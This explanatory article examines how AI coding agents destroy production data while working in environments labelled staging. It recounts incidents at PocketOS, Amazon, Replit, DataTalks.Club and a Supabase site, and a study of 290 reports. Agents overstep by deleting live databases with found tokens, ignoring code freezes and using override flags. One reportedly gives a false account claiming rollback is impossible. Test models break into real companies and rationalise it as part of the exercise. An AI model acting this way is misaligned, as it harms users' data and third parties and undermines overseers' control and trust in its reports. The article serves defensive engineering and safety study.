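# Securing AI agents' runtime environments against destructive actions when the environment is labelled staging

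## What a staging environment is and what its label can and cannot guarantee

A staging environment is a copy of a production system, the live system and data that real users depend on. Teams keep the copy for testing, on the understanding that nothing done there affects production. They record that understanding in a name, a setting or a line of prompt text, none of which limits what a program can delete. Engineers had this problem long before language models, but it matters more now that they give work to models that run commands on their own. In April 2026, an AI coding agent working on a staging task for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, deleted the company's production database with one request to its hosting provider, Railway, as the founder, Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

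### How an agent acts on a machine

An agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", a phrase from the programmer Simon Willison that *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) adopts. The language model only produces text, so it cannot delete anything by itself. To use a tool, it outputs a tool call, which is structured text that names the tool and its arguments. A separate program, the harness, runs the call, adds the result to the session record and passes the whole record back to the model, which picks the next step. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete or when the session reaches a step limit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how coding agents damage files, reports that a session can run to hundreds of rounds.

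Harnesses include built-in tools for routine jobs, such as reading and searching files, and a shell tool that passes any command line to the operating system. Through the shell, an agent can run any program installed on the machine, including programs that send requests to remote services over the internet. The PocketOS deletion was a single shell command that sent such a request. How much a person sees before the agent acts depends on the approval mode. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes modes ranging from confirmation of every action to full autonomy.

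On most operating systems, what a process may do depends mainly on which account started it. A developer who launches an agent from a terminal therefore gives it access to the developer's own files, saved logins and network connections. This is what Zhong and colleagues mean when they write that such agents operate with the user's privileges. Developers do this partly for convenience and partly because the work requires some of that access. Builds read settings from the home directory, package managers write to folders outside the project, and an agent cannot work with a service it has no key for. Somebody would have to set up an account with fewer permissions, so the agent's runtime environment, meaning the machine, files, network access and credentials available to its process, tends to be whatever the developer already had.

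Instructions in the prompt do not narrow it. As Pirch and colleagues put it, such text guides the model's output and enforces nothing.

### Production and its copies

Keeping environments separate is standard advice, and the American standards institute NIST gives two reasons for it in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Separation protects live systems from accidents during development and testing, and it lets a team manage each environment differently, since production needs stability and testing needs freedom to change things. NIST also asks that the test environment mirror the operational one as far as practicable, because otherwise the tests are of little use. Separation and similarity conflict because a more faithful copy tends to contain more of the original system.

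Companies use environment names loosely. A development environment is usually one programmer's machine, a test environment is where automated or manual checks run, and a staging environment is for final checks before release. A preview environment is a temporary copy for one proposed change. Railway's *Preview Deployments with PR Environments* contrasts it with a permanent staging environment, where a team tests many changes together.

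None of these names guarantees a particular degree of separation from production. NIST accepts physical or logical separation, provided that activity in the test environment cannot affect the operational one, and lets the organisation decide how strong a logical barrier must be. A staging system on the same server or in the same cloud account as production can meet this requirement if the barrier is strong enough.

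Railway is a useful example because it keeps much of each environment separate. According to Railway's *Isolate Staging from Production for Compliance*, each environment has its own private network, databases, storage and variables (named settings, often passwords or keys, that a program receives when it starts). A staging program that calls an internal address reaches the staging service and has no private route to the production one. All environments still share the list of project members and the public internet, from which anyone can reach a service with a public address. People usually create a staging environment by duplicating production. This also copies all variables except those somebody has marked as sealed, so an unsealed live payment key ends up in staging.

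According to the guide, staging credentials never grant access to production data. That may well be true of the storage credentials, which Railway issues separately for each environment. But a staging process might also come across a Railway account token, which covers all of a user's resources and workspaces, including those in production.

Some teams deliberately connect staging to production databases to make tests realistic. After an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a customer's live data in July 2025, Replit's chief executive wrote that the agent had been working "in development". He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, as Fortune (2025) reported.

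### Label, belief and reach

People who discuss these failures tend to conflate the environment's label, the agent's belief and the agent's reach. The label is any name, setting, variable or prompt text that states what kind of environment something is. The agent's belief is the assumption about its surroundings that its next call depends on. "Belief" is shorthand here and doesn't imply that the agent has an inner life. The agent's reach is the set of resources that its process can actually read, change or delete.

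A label has an effect only where some piece of code consults it. Railway supplies the environment's name to every program as a variable, for use in logs or guardrails, and a program that reads the variable can refuse to do something dangerous. Railway's deletion service, by contrast, checked the token and nothing else. People know that production and staging differ "even when the API treats them the same", writes Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account of the PocketOS case. (An API is the interface through which programs send requests to a service.)

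Labels work better when they are stored in the resource itself. Since version 5, the web framework Rails has stored the environment's name in a table inside the database. The software firm BigBinary explains that a developer whose development setup points at the production database therefore gets an error when running a command that would wipe it. According to the source code on APIdock, a documentation site, Rails compares the stored name with the current process's environment and stops if they differ. However, setting one variable turns the check off, and the check covers only Rails' own database commands, so it doesn't stop a deletion sent over any other connection.

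A model's belief about its environment can differ from the label because the model may never see the label. The personal blog post *The Dev Environment Your Agent Treated as Production*, on tianpan.co, says that many teams ship one prompt and one set of tool descriptions to every environment, so the environment's name is in the configuration but not in the model's input. The post assumes, without offering data, that the model will then believe it is in production. The PocketOS agent seems to have made the opposite mistake. Asked afterwards, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only". A model's later explanation is weak evidence of what produced the earlier command, but the command could delete things outside staging whether or not the explanation is accurate.

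Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, observed the same gap in experiments where agents worked on databases that held both production and staging data. One of the systems was Valkey, a store with numbered databases in which every connection opens in database 0, where the experimenters had put production. The command FLUSHDB empties whichever database the connection is currently in. Under default settings, 57 Valkey trials permanently lost data, and in 23 of them the agent sent FLUSHDB to clear staging but emptied production. The agents had not switched to the staging database first, although nobody had given them a false label. The experimenters chose the layout and used small models, so the rate is weak evidence about stronger agents or other setups, but the mechanism does not depend on a particular model.

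Work meant for a test environment can destroy production data even when no AI model is involved. GitHub's *Today's Outage* records that in 2010 a configuration error pointed the code-hosting company's test suite at production. The suite destroyed and re-created its database before every run, so it did the same to the production database, which a test job should not have been able to reach. The University of Cambridge's *Data loss incident* (2019) reports that staff lost a day's data when they restored a backup onto the production server, thinking it was the test server.

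A mislabelled environment is one labelled staging, test or some other non-production name whose reach contains at least one production resource, even if no damage has happened. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) uses a similar concept called effective authority, which is what an agent can cause given its combined tools, credentials, network access and enforced controls. The paper describes three developers who ran agents with approvals switched off, in development environments that also held credentials for production databases. Two of the agents deleted production tables, but these were scratch tables that the developers had just made and meant to rebuild, so nothing of value was lost. Salomon, Shaked and Noga work for a security firm and have not released the records, so the case cannot show how common such setups are. It does illustrate why a harmless outcome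 doesn't prove that an environment is safe, since the next task could have named a different table.

### A worked example

A hypothetical company has one cloud account containing a staging database, a production database, and a production storage volume that also holds its own backups. An agent's process runs with an environment variable set to "staging", a password that lets it delete tables in the staging database, and access to a project folder where a colleague once left a configuration file. The file contains a token, a secret string that lets anyone who presents it call a service within the token's scope. This token is valid for the whole account and carries mutation rights, which are permissions to create, change or delete resources.

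| Resource | Can the agent delete it before it reads the file? | And after? |
|---|---|---|
| Tables in the staging database | Yes | Yes |
| The configuration file itself | Yes | Yes |
| The staging database as a whole service | No | Yes |
| The production database | No | Yes |
| The production volume and its backups | No | Yes |

Between the two columns, the agent has read one file, while the label, network rules and account settings have stayed the same. The read would not have drawn attention, because by default none of the six harnesses that Zhong and colleagues compared prompts the user before a built-in tool reads a project file.

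This environment became mislabelled when the colleague saved the file. Reach includes everything the process can get to in any number of steps, and production was two steps away from the start. Someone who audits only the credentials deliberately given to the agent will wrongly conclude that it can reach only staging.

The token's risk to production depends on its scope and its permissions. A token valid only for the staging environment, like the project tokens that Railway offers, would leave the production rows at "No" in both columns. A read-only token for the whole account would let the agent copy production data but not delete it. The environment would still count as mislabelled in that case.

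Agents sometimes use credentials that nobody gave them. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's password in a database table and gave their agents restricted accounts. The agents found and used the password in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused them something. Twenty of those 24 trials involved one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which saw the password in 70 trials. These counts were made after the fact. In the one task designed to test for this behaviour, the agents never found the password and tried to guess administrator accounts instead.

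### Destructive actions and their causes

A destructive action is one that deletes or overwrites data or infrastructure and that the agent's user did not want. Deleting the scratch tables above does not count, because their owners wanted them gone. Zhong and colleagues likewise excluded from their study any report in which the user had asked for the destruction.

A destructive action can result from a mistake the agent makes while pursuing the user's task, from an instruction that an attacker hides in a file or web page the agent reads, or from a person deliberately directing the agent to destroy things. The first kind belongs to what *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) calls operational safety, the study of unintended harm during benign, goal-directed use. Ji and colleagues distinguish three things an instruction can leave open in ordinary use: the action, its object, and the environment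 where it takes effect. An agent can get the action and object right and still cause damage by acting in the wrong environment.

Honest mistakes are the main concern with mislabelled environments, since a false label misleads only someone who meant to stay in staging. They are also more common than attacks in public reports. Among 290 reports of agents misusing files, Zhong and colleagues attributed 130 to an action that did not match the user's intent, 56 to instructions that the model failed to follow, and 21 to injected instructions, with some reports counted in more than one category. People choose what to report, so these counts don't show how often each problem occurs. Limiting what an agent can access works the same way whatever the cause, but a control that relies on the agent's judgment may fail once an attacker's text is in the prompt.

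Proposals for defence fall into five groups. The first is for operators to tell the agent which environment it is in, and for the agent to verify this before it changes anything. The second is to isolate the runtime so that no path leads from it to production. The third is to let agents read what they need but give them very few rights to change anything. The fourth is to expect wrong deletions and make every one reversible. The fifth is to have a person or program check each proposed action before it runs.

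## Recorded cases of agents destroying production data

People or companies affected by five incidents between July 2025 and July 2026 have described them publicly. In all five, the agent's process had the access rights to destroy something live, so a wrong label alone does not explain the damage in any of them. The live system became the target in different ways. In some cases, a credential gave more access than its owner realised. In others, a production address ended up where a tool expects a disposable database, two environments turned out to share one database, or a tool lost its record of which resources were live.

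### Credentials that covered too much

On Friday 24 April 2026, the PocketOS agent (Claude Opus 4.6, running in the code editor Cursor) was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment when it hit a credential mismatch. Crane does not say which credentials disagreed. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the disk where a database keeps its files, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed a token that Railway would accept, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane's team had created that token to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it also worked for every other operation, including deleting production volumes.

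The agent then used curl, a standard program for sending web requests, to send Railway a volumeDelete call. The call contained the token, the name of the operation and the volume's identifier, a string of letters and digits. It didn't specify an environment, and Railway's service didn't require one. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

The word "staging" therefore described the agent's task, not the volume. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains how the agent got the identifier of a production volume. It may have mistaken the production volume for a staging one, or it may have had the right identifier for the volume it meant to delete but wrongly thought that deleting it would not affect production.

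The volume's backups were no longer visible either. Crane concluded that they were gone, citing a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. PocketOS reverted to a three-month-old copy. On Saturday, car-rental firms had no record of bookings for customers who were at the counter, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data.

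Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS eventually recovered all its data. The backups had only looked unavailable, he explains, because the old API route the agent used also deleted Railway's records of them. Railway also keeps separate off-site copies for disasters, but he doesn't say which copy the team restored from. At the time, the same deletion made through Railway's dashboard could have been undone within 48 hours. Railway has since added that delay to the API.

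Crane's and Railway's posts are more reliable sources on this case than the press. For example, Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives the date as "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. Crane wrote that Saturday that the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon", and also placed it one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, both of which point to Friday 24 April.

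Much of the attention went to what Crane calls the agent's confession. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent listed the rules it said it had broken. The list is weak evidence of why it acted, because the model wrote it by continuing a session that already contained the rules, the deletion and a question that presupposed a mistake. It is better evidence of which rules were in the prompt, since Crane confirms that they are consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and the project's own. But the rule the agent quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code. A request to a hosting provider isn't a git command, so read literally, the rule did not cover the deletion.

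Amazon had a less serious case in December 2025, though it disputes the cause. Four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to a customer-facing system. According to The Decoder's summary of the newspaper's report, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "not AI", and blamed a misconfigured role (a set of permissions that a person or program takes on). It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending on Amazon's cloud, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it.

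In its statement, Amazon calls the interruption brief but doesn't give its length or address the claim that Kiro chose to delete the environment. Both accounts can be true, since the role allowed the deletion and Kiro, if the four sources are right, chose to attempt it. Amazon is correct that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but a person might have chosen a smaller repair. GeekWire notes that other outlets cited the incident as an example of the risks of agents. It is a poor example of a misleading label, because nothing in Amazon's account suggests that anyone had marked the environment as safe to delete. It also isn't a case of data loss, since Amazon says the disruption did not affect its storage or database services.

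### A production address in a disposable slot

Prisma is a toolkit that lets programmers describe the structure of a database in code. Each change to that structure becomes a migration, which is a file of commands that run in order, and a project's migrations are kept in a folder as a history. To plan the next migration, Prisma runs all the existing ones from the beginning in a second database, called the shadow database, to determine what structure they produce.

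The replay must start from an empty database, so Prisma wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. This is normally harmless because Prisma creates the shadow database itself and deletes it afterwards, as Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*. But many hosting services don't let programs create databases, so their users set up the shadow database by hand and give Prisma its address. Prisma's documentation confirms that the tool resets that database too. The documentation warns users not to enter the main database's address there, but the warning doesn't prevent them from doing so.

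This label is unusual because the code uses it. The label is an address's position in a command or settings file, and Prisma erases whatever it finds at the address in that position.

On 28 July 2026, an agent gave a production database's address as the shadow database, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). The fullest account, Antipov's *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (2026), is in Russian and draws on the developer's Reddit post. The developer was reworking part of a personal website and had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database, hosted by Supabase. The agent had permission to study the code, run commands, and repair problems in the database's structure and content. It wrote some temporary scripts and used several Prisma commands. It then gave the live database's address when it ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions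 of a database's structure.

Prisma emptied all 22 tables in the live database and began rebuilding it from the project's migrations folder, which was out of date. The site lost almost 130 entries about software tools, 21 page configurations, and its users, reviews and likes. The old migrations didn't include the tables for blog posts and API keys, so those tables were not recreated, even empty. A few minutes later, the agent broke off its routine progress messages to write that it had to stop and check for damage. It then wrote that the database was destroyed and that it was at fault. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

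The evidence does not establish Antipov's headline claim that the model mistook production for a test environment. The command shows only that the agent put the address in the wrong place. The agent might have taken the database for a test copy, or it might have known that the database was live and misunderstood the option. The evidence also rests on a single developer's post, and retellings have already introduced errors. One of the three reports that the AI Incident Database collects dates the event to early August, although Antipov and Madden had both published on 30 July.

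Other users appear to have made the same mistake without an agent. On Railway's help forum, azarapersi describes running the same command with a production address and losing every table, in *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*. yousefnijim reports the same error with a database of 37 tables in *Production PostgreSQL data wiped*. In a May 2026 post, *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command*, the address came from a variable called DATABASE_URL, a common name for the setting that holds the address of an application's main database. azarapersi and yousefnijim both describe the mistake as their own, though an agent could have suggested any of these commands.

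Madden argues that such losses are failures of the tool more than of the agent. He had a commercial reason to say so, since his post on Prisma's blog announced a version without a shadow database, but the forum posts support his claim. A more careful model would presumably make the mistake less often, but the option would remain just as dangerous to anyone who made it.

Madden also mentions a case in which a developer asked an agent to change one field and the agent ended up dropping 87 tables. The project's `.env` file, from which programs read their settings, wrongly pointed at production, and the tool did not check. Madden adds that the error messages of such tools often include the flag that overrides their warnings, and that agents tend to use it.

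### One database for two environments

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies from an application it had been building for nine days with Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. According to SaaStr's account, the agent "panicked" when database queries came back empty and ran destructive commands. There was only one database, so the agent couldn't have picked the wrong one.

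Replit applications at the time used the same database for development and live customers, which SaaStr writes that its team had never imagined. "Development" described the agent's session, but there was no separate development database.

Written prohibitions were no more effective than the staging label. SaaStr had declared a code freeze, during which nobody may change anything, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent kept making changes, and SaaStr says Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze.

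Afterwards the agent claimed it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data by hand. Fortune reported at the time that he suspected the agent had either invented the answer or not known about the recovery options. SaaStr calls the claim a deception, but also says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. That lack of access would be enough to explain a wrong answer without any intent to deceive.

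While Replit was introducing the separate databases that its chief executive had announced, a user reported in a forum thread, *Development Database?*, that the heading "Development Database" appeared above data belonging to real users of a live application, and that no production database was visible. Another user replied that Replit had so far changed only the interface and was still working on splitting the databases of existing applications. Until it did, anyone who trusted the heading would have mistaken live data for test data. Even after the split, an application may use a different database if its owner has added a separate connection address to the stored secrets, according to Replit's documentation.

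### A lost record of what is live

Terraform is a program that creates and deletes cloud resources from a written description. Its state file lists the real resources it manages, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes everything on that list. If the file is missing, Terraform operates as if nothing exists yet.

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course provider DataTalks.Club, lost his course platform to an AI agent, Claude Code, on 26 February 2026. He recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he decided to host a second website in the platform's existing Terraform project, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code advised him to keep the two apart, and he overruled it. He had also just changed computers and left the Terraform state file on the old one, so Terraform planned to build everything from scratch. In an interview with Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*,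 he recalls that the plan listed a hundred resources when he expected five or six. The agent was running in a mode that skips permission prompts, so it had already created some of them by the time he stopped it.

Grigorev told the agent to delete only the duplicate resources, to leave production alone and to show him the list first. While it worked, he copied over an archive of the old Terraform folder and pointed the agent to it so that it could compare the duplicates with the real resources. The agent unpacked the archive into the working folder, and Grigorev didn't notice that this replaced the new state file with the old one. When the agent proposed `terraform destroy` as a simpler way to finish the cleanup, he let it go ahead because he believed the state file listed only duplicates.

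The list of resources that the command would delete now included the course platform. The command deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of students' work, along with the network, the load balancers and the rest of the infrastructure. Amazon's service deletes automatic snapshots along with the database, so those were lost too. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see in his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table in the recovered database held 1,943,200 rows.

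Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That explains the duplicates, but with an empty state file, Terraform had no production resources listed to destroy. The danger arose when the agent unpacked the archive, which restored the correct state file to a folder whose contents Grigorev had until then correctly regarded as disposable.

His instruction to leave production alone could not stop the command, because `terraform destroy` doesn't name the resources it will delete. FLUSHDB, the command in the experiments by Kaya and colleagues, doesn't either. A person or filter reading either command would see the same text whether the target was a scratch copy or the live system.

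### What marked each target as safe

| Case | What marked the target as safe | Main failure | Also present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The session counted as "development" | Shared resource | Agent had direct access to live data |
| Kiro, December 2025 | Nothing, on Amazon's account | Over-broad credential | None reported |
| Grigorev, February 2026 | A state file that he thought listed only duplicates | Lost record of what is live | Two projects, and one project's development and production versions, in one state file |
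| PocketOS, April 2026 | The task concerned staging; nothing marked the volume | Over-broad credential | Token left in an unrelated file |
| Supabase, July 2026 | The address's position in the command | Wrong address in a disposable slot | Agent had direct access to live data |

Sorting the cases involves some judgment. The credentials could be called too broad in every case, because each agent could destroy something it should not have destroyed. The table uses that description only where the extent of the permissions was itself the error. Grigorev and the Supabase developer knew that their agents could reach production, but Crane did not know what the domain token could do.

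In all five cases, the misleading sign was on something near the production database, such as the task, the session, a command option or a file, and no one had named the database itself "staging". Only the user in the Replit forum thread found a false name on the data itself, and that user reported no loss. A team that checked its systems for misnamed databases before any of these incidents would probably have found none.

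The owners also got most or all of their data back in the four cases that involved data loss. These recoveries could give too hopeful a picture, because Grigorev's depended on a copy held by Amazon that he couldn't see, and PocketOS's on backups that its provider's dashboard no longer showed. When an agent deletes files on someone's laptop, there is no hosting provider that might have kept a copy.

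### A study of 290 public reports

Zhong and colleagues prepared the largest study so far, on damage to local files, for SOSP 2026, an operating systems conference. It draws on 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026: 205 issues on GitHub, where developers report bugs, 31 reports from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a public register of security flaws. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97), Codex (61) and Cursor (37).

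Of the 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits (demonstrated attacks), and 83 as weaknesses (flaws reported without evidence that they had done damage). They measured impact using the 207 incidents and exploits, and causes using all 290.

The researchers first read 100 of the reports and defined categories for them. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers compared its labels for the first 100 with their own. They reviewed its output by hand and adjusted the definitions as they went. This is a reasonable way to label several hundred untidy bug reports, but the check was not independent because the people who checked the labels had also written the definitions.

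| Measure | Share of reports where the answer is known |
|---|---|
| Operation | Overwriting or other writes 44%, deletion 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Recovery | Unrecoverable 40%, recoverable with substantial effort 29%, easy to recover 31% |
| Agent's reaction | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, apologised 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| User's awareness | Noticed at once 83%, noticed later 10%, never noticed 8% |

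The loss was unrecoverable in 40% of reports, total in 23% and partial in 17%. Each measure excludes reports where its value was unknown, so the 40% is a share of the reports with a known outcome, not of all 207. Harm extended beyond the project folder in 42% of reports. Overwriting was more common than deletion, though the best-known cases involved deletion. For instance, agents replaced working source files with placeholders or emptied them.

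Zhong and colleagues found that the model contributed to the incident in 168 of 290 reports, the harness in 218 and the user's review of actions in 105, with many reports having several causes. Of the 168 reports involving the model, 76 had an agent pursuing the wrong goal and 50 had an agent going beyond the scope of its task. For example, one user asked an agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all of the project's code. In 28 reports, the harness had shortened a long session and dropped the user's instruction from the model's input. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without approval.

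The higher count for harnesses (218, against 168 for models) doesn't establish that they are more to blame. Most of the reports are bug reports, which people file about software that somebody can fix. The counts of causes also include the 83 weaknesses, which were reported without any accident and are likely to be gaps in guardrails.

The study provides little direct evidence about mislabelled environments. Its categories include wrong goals and wrong scope, but none for acting in the wrong environment. It covers only actions on files, which excludes requests to a hosting provider and Prisma commands against a remote database, and its data collection ended before the PocketOS and Supabase incidents. It does show that agents take unwanted actions for many ordinary reasons, any of which could cause a loss in an environment that can reach production.

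The public reports can't be used to calculate the chance that an agent will destroy something in a given session, because they don't include the total number of sessions. If developers had run ten million sessions in the period, 158 incidents would mean one in about 63,000 sessions, while a billion sessions would make it one in about 6.3 million. Both totals are hypothetical, and the reports are compatible with either. Claude Code's 97 reports against Cursor's 37 also don't show that Claude Code is more dangerous, since it may have had more users or users more inclined to file reports.

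The count of incidents is unreliable too. A report exists only if somebody noticed the damage, connected it with the agent and chose to write about it in public. Companies have reasons not to, and the Kiro outage became widely known because four people spoke to a newspaper. People are more likely to post about a spectacular deletion than about a file they restored in a minute, so the share of severe outcomes may be too high. Harm that users don't notice may be missing altogether. As Zhong and colleagues point out, the known cases of it came from security researchers, and most users have no researcher watching their files. Only the companies that run the harnesses could produce a usable rate, by counting sessions and checking a random sample for unwanted changes.

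## The view that agents should be told where they are and check it

The command `terraform destroy` can delete test resources when run in one folder and a company's live systems when run in another. The main argument for relying on the agent's own knowledge is that a ban on the command blocks both uses, while an agent that knows where it is can run it in the first folder and refuse in the second. This approach requires operators to describe the environment accurately to the agent before it starts, and the agent to stop when it observes something that contradicts the description.

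The agent is in a good position to notice a contradiction because it reads error messages, customer records, dates and addresses during a task and can compare them with what the user asked for. A permission system usually checks one request at a time against existing rules. Supporters can also point to the PocketOS agent, which guessed that its deletion would stay within staging when it should have checked.

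In 2026, several AI companies learned by accident what agents do when the account they receive is false.

### A simulation with a live internet connection

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that three of its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during security tests. The tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Irregular, a firm that builds such tests for AI companies, supplied the environment. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access and did not limit where the models could look for the flag. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other, and the machines had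 a live internet connection.

Each test environment was therefore mislabelled. The challenges asked for attacks, so they provide little evidence of how often a coding agent would do harm on an ordinary staging task. They provide more evidence of how agents treat a false label, because Anthropic had a record of every action and the reasoning the model wrote before it.

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to begin its own review on 23 July. It halted all its cyber evaluations that day and had identified the three incidents by 24 July. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found unauthorised access in six. The two affected organisations it had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

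Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the six runs, all against the same company. Irregular had given the fictional target a name that matched a real website's domain. When the model made no progress against the simulated target, it found the real company, took credentials, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. In a later analysis, Anthropic added that the model had deleted a user's account in one of these runs.

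Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. PyPI removed it within the hour, but fifteen real systems had already installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to enter the company's database. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then dismissed this concern, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. When automated scanners installed the package, it treated them as scripted parts of the exercise.

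An internal research model lost contact with its assigned target, searched for alternatives online, and broke into a company's application. For most of the run, it assumed that the systems it found were part of the exercise. It then recognised that the application had no connection to the exercise and stopped without anyone telling it to.

The research model was the newest of the three, but Anthropic warned against inferring from this that more advanced models handle such situations better, because three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. The warning was justified, because when Anthropic later restarted the research model from the point where it had recognised the real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns.

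### Anthropic's second account

In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that changed both the count and the explanation. While gathering transcripts for an outside investigator, the company had found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target and tried to end the task, but the command to do so failed. The model tried to give up seven more times. It also entered a third party's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's private information. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

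In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, on the grounds that the models believed they were in a simulation. It now regrets making strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. The September assessment still blames the open connection, but adds two faults in the models: biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, where it keeps trying to finish the task even when this could do harm.

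The case for biased reasoning is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the incident, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the incident, the model had clearly called the evidence real at about 1% of its actions. Some of this gap may be reasonable, because the model had read a prompt that ruled out internet access and the fresh copies had not. But the false label can't account for everything, because the model's answers to a second test changed while the prompt stayed the same. In that test, Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had decided to publish the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. That share fell to about 15% by action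 250 and to near zero by the time it published the package, around action 1,400.

Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript so others can check the analysis. It has also given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to transcripts and employees for an initial eight-week investigation of all four incidents. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's 5 November 2026 report on the pace of Anthropic's research comes from a separate project.

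### Other companies in the same environment

Models from two other companies had also reached the internet from Irregular's tests. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that its models had received the same false assurance about internet access. One of them exploited a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name, then found and used credentials for operating that site. Two days later, Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a security flaw after Irregular accidentally gave it internet access. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) cites a report in The Information that identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1.

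According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the firm normally checks that a fictional company's name doesn't belong to a real one, but the check missed the real domain in this test because the domain was little known. The instructions also gave the models the internal network addresses where they should find the target, and in the vast majority of runs the models stayed within those addresses. Irregular reports that the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns.

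Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario. This explanation fits the runs involving the real domain, but each of the three incidents in Anthropic's July disclosure had a different scenario, so the open connection must have affected more than one scenario. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, complained that the post contained nothing new and didn't give the number of incidents. Readers can't calculate that number from the rate of one in 10,000, because Irregular did not publish the number of simulations.

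The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that this was a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, not four independent model failures. A shared environment explains why models from three competing companies got out, and Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents. But models behave differently even when placed at the same point in the same record. When rerun from the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 held back every time.

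Such cases have continued. By 10 October 2026, Willison (2026) had filed 20 blog posts under a tag for accidental cyberattacks by models in testing. One post quotes a New York Times report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a form on the State Department's website.

### How a false label misleads a careful agent

A label in a prompt can become false without anyone intending to deceive. "You have no internet access" may be true of the setup its author had in mind, but it stays in the prompt when someone copies the text to another environment or changes the network. Someone can also register a real domain that matches a fictional company long after the test's designers checked the name, so Irregular now recommends repeating the check before each run.

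A false label is especially misleading to an agent that trusts its instructions and weighs evidence properly. Suppose an agent is 99% sure it is in a simulation because the prompt says so. It then sees something ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of a simulation fall from 99 to 1 to 9.9 to 1, so the agent should still be about 91% sure. A second independent sign of the same strength would bring it to roughly even odds, and a third would bring it down to 9%. Without the label, an agent that started at 50% would have reached 9% after the first sign, so in this example the labelled agent needs two more signs to reach the same level of doubt and can keep making mistakes in the meantime.

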